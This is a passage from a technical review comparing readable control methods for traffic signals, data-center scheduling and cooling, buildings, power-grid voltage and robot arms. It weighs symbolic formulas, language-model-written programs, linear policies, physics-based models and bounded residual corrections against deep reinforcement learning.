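A traffic-signal controller repeatedly chooses a phase, which is a group of movements through a junction that get a green light together. Readability matters partly for legal reasons. Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2020) argue in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* that transport agencies are liable for drivers' safety and so are unlikely to accept signals they can't interpret and adjust.

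Their controller computes a score, the precedence, for every permitted combination $\Phi$ of movements and gives green to the highest:

$$g(s,\Phi)=\Big[\sum_{\varphi\in\Phi}\sum_{i=1}^{6}(w_i\,s_i)^{p_i}\Big]\cdot\sum_{j=1}^{4}(w'_j f_j)^{p'_j}$$

The six measurements $s_i$ for each movement $\varphi$ include the number of stopped vehicles, their waiting time and the speed of approaching traffic. The flags $f_j$ record how long the junction must stay partly or wholly red before the change, which lets the controller penalize frequent switching. Every combination has its own weights and exponents. The function is monotone, so a rise in any one measurement always pushes the score in the same direction. An engineer can therefore explain why the lights changed by pointing to the queue that grew. In a simplified example, westbound traffic keeps its green light with a score of 22.5 against 19.3,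 mainly because vehicles are approaching its left-turn lane at speed. If the eastbound turn lane is too short for its usual queue, the engineer can raise the weight on that queue.

Ault and colleagues simulated a junction in Murray, Utah, that handles more than 50,000 vehicles a day. They compared their formula with a deep RL controller and with actuated signals, the common kind that respond to vehicle detectors. An evolutionary search over the formula's constants cut delays by up to 30% compared with the actuated signals and was competitive with deep RL. But the search took at least 600 simulated days to match the actuated signals, and nearly 4,000 more to stabilize. A faster version trained a neural network alongside the formula and adjusted the formula to choose the same phases as the network. The resulting formula cut delays by up to 19.4%, less than the network did alone. Imitation worked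 much better here than on the Industrial Benchmark, perhaps because the formula controlled the junction throughout and the network labeled the states that the formula reached.

At this junction the function had 352 adjustable constants. Because the function is monotonic, a reader can see whether each measurement raises or lowers a score, but needs a computer to work out which phase is chosen.

Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *SymLight*, searched for much shorter formulas. Their controller scores each movement from eight measurements, adds up the scores of the movements in each phase, and gives green to the phase with the highest total. One formula serves every junction in a city and contains at most six operations. A formula found for a junction in Hangzhou was

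$$L\times D^2$$

where $L$ is how full the incoming lane is, and $D$ is the share of the junction's vehicles that are on that lane and close enough to get through during one green light. If two lanes are equally full but one has twice as many vehicles near the junction, its priority is four times as high.

The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, also underlies the Go program AlphaGo. It builds a formula one symbol at a time, so that $L\times D^2$ becomes the list ×, $L$, ×, $D$, $D$. From an unfinished formula $f$, it usually adds the symbol $\tau$ with the highest value of

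$$Q(f,\tau)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(f)}{N(f,\tau)}}$$

$Q$ is the best score so far of any finished formula that began this way. $N(f)$ counts the visits to $f$, and $N(f,\tau)$ counts how often the search then chose $\tau$. The second term is large for symbols the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of this term. When the search reaches a new beginning, it completes the formula at random, favoring pairs of symbols common in the ten best formulas so far. It then simulates the traffic and updates $Q$ for every beginning of the new formula.

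In simulations based on real traffic records, Liao and colleagues report that their policies produced shorter average journey times than any of the neural policies on all six road networks. At the first Hangzhou junction, the average was 90 seconds, compared with 103 for the best neural policy. The average was 410 seconds compared with 490 on four junctions in Los Angeles, and 119 compared with 121 at a second Hangzhou junction.

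Some of this advantage probably arose because the search could optimize average travel time directly, whereas most neural methods for traffic train on local substitutes such as queue length. Training was also unreliable for some of the networks. At the first Hangzhou junction, travel times for two of them had standard deviations of more than 40 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for the formulas. A better-trained network might do as well as a formula, but a city would need to know how to produce one.

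The formulas performed better in unfamiliar places. Liao and colleagues took policies trained at the second Hangzhou junction and ran them unchanged in Los Angeles. Journeys averaged 462 seconds with the formulas, more than 860 with two of the neural policies, and 588 with MaxPressure, a hand-written rule that needs no training. The formulas are also small enough to run on the cheap chip in an Arduino Uno hobby computer, though the study did not use one to control a real junction.

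### Google's scheduling rule

The strongest real-world evidence for direct search comes from data centers. Google's Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors (CPUs) are idle, no further job will fit and those processors are stranded. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model helped find a better rule for choosing machines.

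AlphaEvolve resembles genetic programming, with a language model in place of random crossover and mutation. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. The language model takes promising earlier versions and their scores as input and proposes an edit. The system then runs, scores and stores the edited program. Because the language model can use common programming techniques, far fewer of its edits are useless than if they were random.

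For Borg, the search started from the rule that Google was already using and scored each new version in a simulator built from past workloads. It arrived at this formula:

$$\text{score}=-\Big(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free CPUs that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Take a job that needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory:

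| Free on the machine | $c$ | $m$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CPUs, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3 |
| 4 CPUs, 40 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8 |

The job goes to the first machine, which then has room for exactly one more job of the same kind. On the second, it would leave 2 CPUs and 36 GB of memory free, and some of that memory might never be used. This preference comes from the fractions $m/c$ and $c/m$, whose sum is 2 when the job uses equal shares of both resources and grows as the shares diverge.

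The formula beat the old rule on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, so Google deployed it across all its data centers. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise be stranded. Novikov and colleagues say that Google chose this approach over deep RL because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for deep RL, so the size of the performance difference is unknown.

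Borg first filters out machines that can't run a job, and the formula only ranks the rest, so a bad ranking can waste capacity but can't send the job to a machine without enough memory. This filter would limit the harm from a neural network's bad rankings equally well. It helps explain why Google could replace the rule everywhere after tests in simulation.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system, reports that the system has become a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days it found better rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. For power grids, it improved a black-box neural network instead of replacing it. The network calculates how much each power station should produce, and the share of problems for which it found a workable answer rose from 14% to over 88%.

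### Controllers written by language models

Several research groups have since asked language models to write complete controllers. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) also gave the model pictures of each program's behavior to help it identify what had gone wrong. On new test cases of a lunar-landing task, the programs scored 0.82 and networks trained with the RL algorithm PPO scored 0.85. On a car-racing task, the programs scored 96.4 and the networks 94.5. Twenty graduate students in computer science reported that they could understand the code, but the researchers did not test whether the students could predict what it would do.

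Programs don't always perform as well as neural networks. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to evolve a 59-line program for lunar landing. The program divides the descent into three stages by height and applies simple tests in each. In the last stage, for example, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.2 units. Its average reward was 143.6, compared with 214 for a PPO network with about the same amount of practice, but it succeeded in 70% of its landings, compared with the network's 60%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the program's sharp thresholds work very well in some conditions and fail abruptly in others. They scored programs on ten landings each, and if the success rates come from samples of that size, the two controllers differ by a single landing. The network wasn't especially strong either,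 since the teacher in *DiPRL* scored 283 on a lunar-landing task.

Newer language models do better. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) compares AI programming agents with deep RL on 13 tasks in which a controller uses jets or heaters to steady a moving fluid. The agents had the same number of simulated steps as deep RL and could write any explicit rule but no neural network. Their best controllers beat the best deep RL result on eight tasks, matched it on two and fell short on three. In a turbulent channel, the rule cut drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for deep RL. Performance depended heavily on the agent, with average scores on seven of the tasks ranging from 0.50 for the weakest to 1.13 for the strongest, where 1 matches deep RL.

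One of these controllers steadies a thin film of falling liquid. It measures the average flow, slope and curvature of the waves upstream of each jet, waits 11 steps for the waves to arrive, and then pushes against them. When the researchers increased the number of jets from five to ten, the controller's structure stayed the same and a few constants changed, including the delay, which fell from 11 steps to 8. A fluid engineer can check the new delay against the speed of the waves.

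### A readable program that got stuck

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) studied hot steel rolling, in which a mill squeezes a heated slab thinner over several passes. The controller chooses how far to squeeze, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote Python programs, received each one's results from eight simulated cases, and revised them. The best program scored 55.5, against 41.0 for a simple rule the researchers wrote by hand. Only one of 52 search runs found it. The median run's best program scored 30.4, so a single run would probably have done worse than the hand-written rule. The researchers did not compare the programs with a neural policy.

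They also built an automatic checker, which proved three safety properties for all 174 programs they examined. One was that the mill never squeezes the slab below its target thickness. Then they tried the best program on 42 unfamiliar cases, and in five of them it never finished. In one, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick and the target was 2 mm, so the remaining 3.400015 mm was just over the 3.4 mm limit for a single pass. The program switched to another rule, which set a squeeze of 0.5 mm. The mill doesn't carry out squeezes under 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the program repeated the command until time ran out.

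Each line of this program is easy to read, and its safety proofs were correct, but none of the checks required the program to make progress. Siboni and colleagues found the fault by testing. Because the code was readable, they could then trace the fault to a single comparison and write a one-line check that would have caught it. They also found that a cautious branch, meant to split the last squeeze into two, can never run because an earlier line always handles those cases. An engineer skimming the code might have counted that branch as a safeguard.

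### Where direct search struggles

The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of measurements. A formula with six two-input operations has seven places for measurements. The eight traffic measurements can fill those places in about 2 million ways, and the Industrial Benchmark's 180 inputs can fill them in about 6 quadrillion, not counting the choice of operations and constants. Hein and colleagues still found good formulas because a few of the inputs were enough. Extra information can also make a search worse. When Garnier and colleagues gave an agent data on the whole flow around a cylinder, its best controller scored −0.33, compared with −0.12 using only the usual sensors. A traffic network is easier than its size suggests because one formula can serve every junction. The lines and generators of a power grid are less alike, so a single short formula may not suit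 them all.

Genetic programming also tests too many formulas to be practical with a slow simulator. One run on the Industrial Benchmark tested about 1,000 formulas in each of 1,000 generations, from 100 starting points and for 100 steps each, or 10 billion steps. At a thousandth of a second per step, that would take one processor almost four months. Language models need far fewer attempts, and even the longest steel-rolling search was limited to 40. They can therefore work with a detailed building simulator that would be too slow for genetic programming. Any search still depends on the simulator being accurate in the situations that matter.

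A formula can be short and still hard to understand. Another of the traffic formulas, $L\times\min(D,D^2)$, is identical to $L\times D^2$, but only a reader who remembers that $D$ never exceeds 1 will notice. Google's scheduling formula is harder to interpret. If a machine has exactly 2 CPUs and 4 GB free, the job in the earlier example would fill it completely and strand nothing, yet the machine scores −4, below the −3 of the machine with twice as much room. A machine with 40 CPUs and 80 GB free scores −2.1, the best of the three. The formula therefore ranks emptier machines above a perfect fit, and Novikov and colleagues don't explain why that should reduce waste. An engineer can check any of these scores with a calculator, but judging whether this ranking is sensible requires knowing how jobs arrive and finish across the whole data center.

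## The case for linear and physics-based controllers

Genetic programming and language models can propose almost any formula, and someone then has to work out why it works. Many control engineers would rather choose a type of formula they already understand and fit only its parameters. They think a weighted sum of the measurements, or a model of the plant short enough to write on a page, can achieve much of what deep RL does.

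### Linear policies and random search

A linear policy multiplies the state by a matrix of constants:

$$a=Ks$$

Each row of $K$ holds the weights for one action. The heating formula $0.3\,(21.2-T)+0.02\,(5-T_{\text{out}})$ from the genetic programming example is a linear policy. Its state consists of the two temperature differences, and $K$ is the pair (0.3, 0.02). A PID controller is also linear if its state includes the accumulated error and the rate of change.

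A linear policy is optimal when the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action, plus random noise, and the cost grows with the square of the errors and of the control effort. Engineers can then calculate $K$ from a standard equation. Real plants don't meet these conditions exactly, but many behave almost linearly when a controller holds them near their setpoints.

Without a model of the plant, random search can find $K$ by trial and error. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, start from a method that is at least 50 years old:

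1. Set every number in $K$ to zero.
2. Draw $N$ random matrices $\delta_i$ of the same size as $K$.
3. For each one, run the system with $K+\nu\delta_i$ and again with $K-\nu\delta_i$, where $\nu$ is a small number, and record the returns $r_i^+$ and $r_i^-$.
4. Move $K$ toward the changes that helped, and go back to step 2:

$$K\leftarrow K+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_i^+-r_i^-\big)\,\delta_i$$

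Suppose $K$ is (0.3, 0.02), $\nu$ is 0.02 and the only random direction is (0.5, −1). The search tries (0.31, 0.00) and (0.29, 0.04). If their returns are −52 and −50, the second is better, and with $\alpha=0.005$ the policy moves to (0.295, 0.03).

Mania and colleagues refined the method by dividing each step by the standard deviation of the returns, rescaling the measurements to similar ranges, and ignoring directions in which both trials did badly.

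### Linear policies against neural networks

In the late 2010s, researchers often measured progress in deep RL on six simulated robots that had to swim, hop, run or walk. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues trained linear policies for all six with a standard RL algorithm and compared their scores with published scores for neural networks. A year later, Mania and colleagues used random search on the same tasks.

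| Robot | Linear policy (Rajeswaran and colleagues) | Neural network (published scores) | Best linear policy (Mania and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

The linear policies in the first column were never more than 14% behind the networks. The last column gives the best result for a linear policy over many settings, so a single training run may do worse.

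Both groups concluded that researchers had credited neural networks with success on these tasks without first trying something simpler. The scoring also inflated every method's results. The humanoid earned 5 points for each step without a fall, so it could collect almost 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. Researchers had nevertheless compared methods by how quickly they reached 2,500 points, or 5,280 in Rajeswaran and colleagues' own study.

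The results also depended on chance. Most studies repeated each training run fewer than ten times. Because random search takes little computation, Mania and colleagues were able to repeat it 100 times per robot. It succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the robots but only 20% of the time on the walker. Some of the humanoids learned to hop on one leg or walk backward.

### Where linear policies fall short

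Even in 2018, some networks did much better than random search. After ten million simulated steps on HalfCheetah, soft actor-critic, then a new deep RL method, scored about 11,500, compared with 5,024 for random search. It also scored higher on the ant, about 2,500 to 2,072, but slightly lower on the hopper and the walker.

Linear policies also did less well when starting conditions varied. In the standard tasks the robots start upright, and the trained walker couldn't get up after a small push knocked it over. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore started some training runs with the walker lying on the ground. The linear policy learned to get up and walk, but less efficiently than a neural network. The best policy was a weighted sum of 500 sine waves, each computed from a random mixture of the measurements, and it would be no easier to read than a network.

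*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) reported that linear policies trained to imitate an expert did not become competitive on the ant and humanoid robots within a reasonable training time. Good linear policies exist for both robots, so the failure probably came from the search rather than from the linear form.

The main restriction of linear controllers for infrastructure is that each measurement has a fixed effect. In a linear heating policy, one more degree of cold adds the same amount of heating whether electricity is cheap or expensive. To tolerate a cooler room at peak prices, the policy needs an input that multiplies price by temperature, or a separate set of weights for expensive hours.

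Mania and colleagues also compared random search with the control engineer's usual approach, which is to fit a model to the data and calculate $K$ from it. On a small linear system that is unstable without control, the usual approach needed orders of magnitude less data. They recommended more work on such methods, with models whose form comes from the physics of the system.

### A house described by four numbers

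For a building, the simplest such model is the one-room heat equation, known as a resistance-capacitance model because an electrical circuit obeys an equation of the same form. For the house in Indiana, Mulayim and colleagues added a term for the heat that the air exchanges with the building's mass:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{T_m-T}{R_m}+\frac{T_{\text{out}}-T}{R_{\text{out}}}+Q_{\text{heating}}+Q_{\text{other}}$$

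| Parameter | Fitted value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 6.5 kWh/°C | Warming the house by 1 °C takes 6.5 kWh, ignoring losses |
| $R_{\text{out}}$ | 2.04 °C/kW | When the house is 20 °C warmer than the outdoor air, it loses 20 / 2.04 = 9.8 kW |
| $R_m$ | 1.06 °C/kW | Air 1 °C colder than the building's mass gains 0.94 kW from it |
| $T_m$ | 20.6 °C | Temperature of the building's mass, which the model treats as constant |

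The researchers estimated $R_{\text{out}}$ from steady nights, when there was no sun, and $R_m$ and $C$ from periods when the temperature was changing. The occupants had programmed the thermostat to drop at night, so each day provided a fall and a rise in temperature to learn from. A separate statistical model predicted $Q_{\text{other}}$, the heat from sunlight, people and appliances, so the controller relied on more than the four numbers.

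After adjustment for the weather, MPC with this model used 18.1% less heating energy than a constant setpoint (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%). Some of the saving came from keeping the house cooler, at an average of 19.1 °C instead of 19.9 °C. For the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the saving was 11.3%.

Readable parameters can still be wrong. The RL controller in the same house used the same equation, but its fit gave an $R_{\text{out}}$ of 1.07 and a $T_m$ of 26.25 °C. Mulayim and colleagues consider the two sets of values similar, but the second describes a house with half the insulation and walls that constantly heat it at 26 °C. Leaving $Q_{\text{other}}$ aside, the two models predict the same heating need for a room at 20 °C when it is about 8 °C outside, but at 0 °C the second predicts almost 40% more. The high wall temperature may be compensating for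 heat from people and appliances, which the second model leaves out.

Good predictions didn't guarantee a sensible model. Some of the RL controller's other fits predicted temperatures more accurately but badly underestimated the effect of the heating. The researchers noticed this by simulating one hour at full power.

### Networks that get the direction right

A circuit with one capacitance is a crude model of a building, and a neural network can fit the building's records more closely. But the records contain almost no cases of heating on a hot day or cooling on a cold one, so a network may not learn how heating affects the temperature. In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary network on more than three years of data from a Swiss apartment. The network sometimes predicted a warmer room with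 the cooling on than with the heating on, and an RL controller trained on such a model could learn to cool a room that is already cold.

Their remedy splits the predicted temperature into two parts, $T_k=D_k+E_k$. A neural network computes $D$ from sunlight, the time and its own previous value. The rest is a short physical formula:

$$E_{k+1}=E_k+a\,u_k-b\,(T_k-T^{\text{out}}_k)-c\,(T_k-T^{\text{next}}_k)$$

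Here $u_k$ is the heating power and $T^{\text{next}}$ is the temperature of the neighboring room. Training fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ together with the network. Since the heating power never enters the network, its effect on the temperature $j$ steps later is exactly

$$\frac{\partial T_{k+j}}{\partial u_k}=a\,(1-b-c)^{\,j-1}$$

This is positive whenever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive and $b+c$ is less than 1. The effect of heating fades with time but never turns into cooling, even in weather that wasn't in the network's training data. The same proof covers the outdoor temperature and the neighboring room, but not sunlight, which is an input to the network.

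On data held back from training, the constrained networks had lower errors than the unconstrained ones, which had overfitted. The constrained network was less accurate than a resistance-capacitance model when predicting one hour ahead (an average error of 0.31 °C against 0.19 °C) but more accurate three days ahead (0.88 °C against 1.48 °C).

Montazeri, Remlinger and Bejar Haro (2025), in *Fully data-driven and modular building thermal control with physically consistent modeling*, trained a deep RL controller in a simulator built from a physically consistent network. The controller chooses the desired room temperature, and a small module for each room converts it into heating commands. Adapting the controller to another room requires replacing only that module, using a few weeks of data. In simulations and real tests, the controller used an average of 26% less energy than rule-based control,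 without reducing comfort. Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025), in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a controller on a constrained model and estimated potential savings of 31.4%.

In this arrangement, the guarantee applies only to the simulator. The policy trained in it is an ordinary neural network, and the proof does not rule out that it will turn off the heating in a cold room.

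### Voltage controllers that have to settle

Other designs build the guarantee into the policy itself. On a sunny day, solar panels push up the voltage on a local power line. Their inverters can pull it back down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth along the line without delivering energy. If the inverters react too strongly, the voltage swings below and above its target by growing amounts.

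Let $e_t$ be the voltage error in percent, $g(e_t)$ the extra reactive power that an inverter absorbs in response, and $x$ the drop in voltage per unit absorbed. Then

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-x\,g(e_t)$$

If $g(e)$ always has the same sign as $e$ and is smaller in size than $2|e|/x$, each error is smaller than the one before. If $g$ is also continuous, the error shrinks to zero.

Suppose absorbing 100 kilovars lowers the voltage by 0.5%, so the limit is 400 kilovars per percent of error. A controller that absorbs 100 kilovars per percent reduces an error of 4% to 2%, then to 1%. A controller that absorbs 500 kilovars per percent turns the same 4% error into −6%, then 9%.

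The function $g$ can be a neural network if its design keeps it within these limits. RL can then choose how strongly to react to small and large errors, and the voltage will settle whatever RL learns. For many inverters on one line, a similar argument works with a matrix in place of $x$. The guarantee depends on knowing $x$, though. If the operator reconnects the line and doubles $x$, the safe limit falls by half. The proof also assumes a response that an inverter with no capacity left can't deliver.

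### Google's linear model of a server floor

The best-documented large test of a learned linear model took place in a Google data center. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues used the model to control the fans and water valves of dozens of cooling units on one server floor. Each unit had its own PID controller, and because these worked independently, some units could sit nearly idle while others ran at full power.

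The researchers replaced them with MPC, using a model in which each temperature and pressure is a weighted sum of recent measurements and commands:

$$x_t=\sum_{k=1}^{5}A_k\,x_{t-k}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}B_k\,u_{t-k}+C\,d_{t-1}$$

Each time step is 30 seconds long. $x$ contains the temperatures and air pressures, $u$ contains the fan speeds and valve positions, and $d$ contains the server load and the temperature of the incoming water. In the model, each measurement depends only on nearby units, and identical parts of the floor share weights.

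To fit the weights, the researchers varied every fan and valve at random within safe limits for three hours. A model fitted to a week of ordinary PID operation, 56 times as much data, led to costs about 7% higher under comparable conditions. The PID controllers had kept everything so steady that the records contained little information about what a fan or valve does.

MPC cost 6% less to run than PID control when it used the PID controllers' temperature targets, and about 9% less when it controlled the air in front of the servers directly. These figures compare about a day of each MPC version with a week of PID control, and PID was cheaper when the servers were lightly loaded and the incoming water was cold. The 17.9% cost reduction reported in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) is the fall in the mathematical objective that MPC minimized, in the same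 comparison that showed a 6% saving in money.

Later studies report larger savings but use different baselines. In *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026), MPC used about 28% less cooling energy than a PID controller under the same workload. Neural controllers have advanced too. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization* cites savings of 14–21% from an RL controller that was trained on recorded data and deployed in a working data center in 2025. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

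Lazic and colleagues considered a mixture of linear models perhaps the most promising improvement. In *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026), a single linear formula for a data center's power use was wrong by 6,050 W on average. Eight linear formulas, each for a different range of workloads, reduced the error to 425 W. Each formula has two slopes and a constant, so all eight contain only 24 numbers.

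### What an engineer can read

A linear policy is easy to follow only when it is small. HalfCheetah has 17 measurements and 6 motors, so its $K$ has 102 weights. The humanoid has 376 measurements and 17 motors, so its $K$ has 6,392. Weights on related measurements can also nearly cancel, as they did in the rule for the office in Boulder, so a reader may learn little about the policy from a single weight.

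An engineer can read an MPC controller's model and goal, but can't solve the optimization behind each action in their head. Google's controller chose about 1,200 numbers every 30 seconds. If none of them reached a limit, the solution would be a linear policy. But each can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which allows up to $3^{1200}$ combinations, and each combination can have its own linear formula. MPC on this scale therefore fails Lipton's test of simulatability.

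The controller's goal is still useful to read. In the Indiana house, MPC weighed electricity at 15 cents per kWh against a price for each degree of discomfort. Mulayim and colleagues multiplied that price by 1.1 during the day and 0.2 at night. An occupant who wakes up cold can find the 0.2 and object to it, and the researchers can reply that a high price at night would have made the controller less likely to warm the house before morning.

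MPC also produces a prediction with every action, which helps to locate faults. Suppose a room reached only 18 °C. If the plan predicted 20 °C, the model, the forecast or the equipment was at fault. If the plan predicted 18 °C, the goal or the limits allowed the room to be that cold. A neural policy that outputs only an action provides no prediction to check.

Some of this is lost when a neural network replaces the solver. *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) trains a policy in advance using the model and the goal. In simulation, the policy used up to 11.17% less energy than rule-based control. Engineers can still read the model and the goal, but they have to test whether the trained policy follows them.

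Engineers can interpret only the physical part of a physically consistent network. The one in the Swiss apartment has more than three million weights, plus four constants for heating, cooling and heat loss. An engineer can quickly check the constants and be sure that the model will never treat heating as cooling, but can't tell from the weights what it will predict for a sunny day in March.

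## Adding a bounded learned correction to a classical controller

A residual policy combines a classical controller with a neural network. The plant receives

$$u=u_{\text{base}}+r,\qquad |r|\le d$$

where $u_{\text{base}}$ is the output of the classical controller (the base), $r$ is the network's correction, and $d$ is the largest correction allowed. Suppose a PID controller asks for 30% of full compressor speed and $d$ is 10 percentage points. The heat pump then runs at between 20% and 40%, whatever the network computes. The hope is that engineers can read and approve the base, while the network recovers some of the performance that a simple controller gives up.

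### Origins in robotics

Two groups proposed the method for robot arms in 2018. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) tested it on an arm that had to push a block into the gap between two standing blocks without knocking them over. Conventional control moves the arm accurately, but contact and friction are hard to model. On the real robot, a hand-designed controller succeeded in all 20 trials when the standing blocks were straight, but in only 2 of 20 when they were misaligned. After less than three hours of training, the controller with a learned correction succeeded in all 20 trials with straight blocks and 15 of 20 with misaligned blocks.

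Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, point out that training needs no new algorithm if one treats the base controller as part of the plant:

1. Measure the state and compute $u_{\text{base}}$.
2. Compute $r$ with the network, add some random noise to try out different corrections, and apply the sum.
3. Record the state, the correction, the reward and the next state.
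4. Update the network with an ordinary RL algorithm, as if $r$ were the only action, and return to step 1.

The base can be any program, including a list of if-then rules, because the algorithm only has to compute how changes in the network affect $r$. Silver and colleagues set the network's last layer to zero before training, so the controller starts with the base's performance instead of random behavior. In one of their simulated tasks, the base pushed a block across a table that had much less friction than the base's designer had assumed, and the block slid off the edge. After a million steps, the correction had solved the problem, while RL without a base had not yet learned to touch the block.

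Neither group's formula limits the size of the learned correction $r$. Silver and colleagues say that a poor base controller's output may serve only as a hint about which actions to try. Johannink and colleagues argue that their base controller keeps the arm stable, but only if one ignores the learned correction.

### A limit on the action is not a limit on the system

A small $d$ does limit one kind of opacity, since anyone who can calculate $u_{\text{base}}$ knows the next action to within $d$. It guarantees much less about the plant. Take a base loop that removes 10% of any deviation $x$ from the setpoint at each step:

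$$x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+r_t,\qquad |r_t|\le 0.5$$

If the network adds 0.5 at every step, $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.95, then about 1.36, and approaches

$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.9}=5$$

The error $x$ can settle at 5, ten times the largest correction, because at that point the base controller removes 0.5 per step and the network adds 0.5 back. If $x$ is a room's temperature error in degrees Celsius, the room could end up 5 °C too warm even though every correction stayed within its limit.

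With a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, $x$ could reach 50. With a factor of 1, nothing pulls $x$ back, so it can grow by 0.5 per step without limit. A battery's charge behaves like this if the base controller controls only its power. An extra megawatt of charging adds a megawatt-hour every hour, however strictly the controller limits the power.

The loop with the factor 0.9 stays within 5 because it has a property called input-to-state stability. *Additive-Decomposition-Based Output Feedback Tracking Control* (2011) gives the standard definition, which for a correction $r$ reads

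$$\|x(t)\|\le \beta\big(\|x(0)\|,t\big)+\gamma\Big(\sup_{s\le t}\|r(s)\|\Big)$$

The term $\beta$ is the effect of the starting state and fades with time, and $\gamma$ is a function of the largest correction so far. In the example, $\beta$ is $0.9^t\,|x(0)|$ and $\gamma$ is ten times the largest correction. If the factor were 1 instead of 0.9, no such $\gamma$ would exist.

To claim that a plant with a learned correction is safe, engineers have to prove that the base loop has this property, calculate $\gamma$, and check that the largest possible deviation is acceptable. The proof also has to cover the delays and limits of real equipment. For instance, if the base can remove at most 0.4 per step, a steady correction of 0.5 makes $x$ grow by at least 0.1 per step indefinitely. An action filter that monitors $x$ as well as $r$ could stop the drift, but it would need its own proof.

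Outside disturbances use up part of the same margin. If the safe limit for $x$ is 5, the example loop can absorb a total of 0.5 per step. If the weather can contribute 0.3, only 0.2 is left for the network's correction. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) applies this reasoning to a robot arm and calls the margin the "admissible residual budget". It assumes the worst case, in which the network pushes in exactly the wrong direction, and varies the limit on the correction with the arm's current state. The arm's error then stays within a proven range even if the network fails completely.

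Such a proof is harder if the network can change the base controller. Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller*, use a network to reset the three PID coefficients at every step. An engineer can read the coefficients at any moment but can't predict their next values without running the network. Automating tuning is useful because the usual tuning rules must be reapplied often in plants whose behavior changes over time, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note. But *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) warns that giving a learned policy access to the base controller weakens any safety guarantee the base provides.

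### Correcting a voltage controller

Residual policies suit local power networks because operators often have a roughly correct model of the network. An optimizer can calculate how much reactive power each solar inverter or similar device should supply or absorb from the electrical properties of every line, but the operator's records of those properties may be inaccurate.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, simulated three networks with 33, 69 and 118 buses (the points where lines, loads and generators connect). They gave the base controller, an optimizer, a deliberately wrong model that overstated the resistance and reactance of every line by 50% in the two smaller networks and by 30% in the largest. The learned correction was limited to a range half as wide as each device's full range. For example, it could adjust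 an inverter that can supply or absorb 2 megavars (a unit of reactive power) by up to 1 megavar in either direction.

Training used 300 days of data. For the first ten days, the corrections stayed close to zero while the computer collected experience, so the residual policy performed like its base. Its performance then fluctuated slightly before it outperformed the base. Plain RL, which had no base, performed poorly at first and needed time to catch up.

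Over the last 50 days, the residual policy did much better than the base and slightly better than plain RL. Liu and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of an ideal optimizer with the correct model. The table gives the reduction in this shortfall compared with plain RL.

| Network | Controlled devices | Correction over the full range | Correction over half the range | With a second, smaller correction |
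|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 4 | 28% | 44% | 81% |
| 69 buses | 5 | 15% | 50% | 80% |
| 118 buses | 10 | 55% | 75% | 78% |

The paper says the shortfall fell "to" the percentages in the last two columns, but its breakdown adds up only if the shortfall fell "by" those percentages. The paper shows the gain over the base in charts, without giving a percentage.

These percentages make the benefit over plain RL look larger than it is, because plain RL was already close to the ideal. The base controller did worst of all the methods, as expected given the large errors in its model. An operator with better records would start from a better base controller and have less to gain from a correction.

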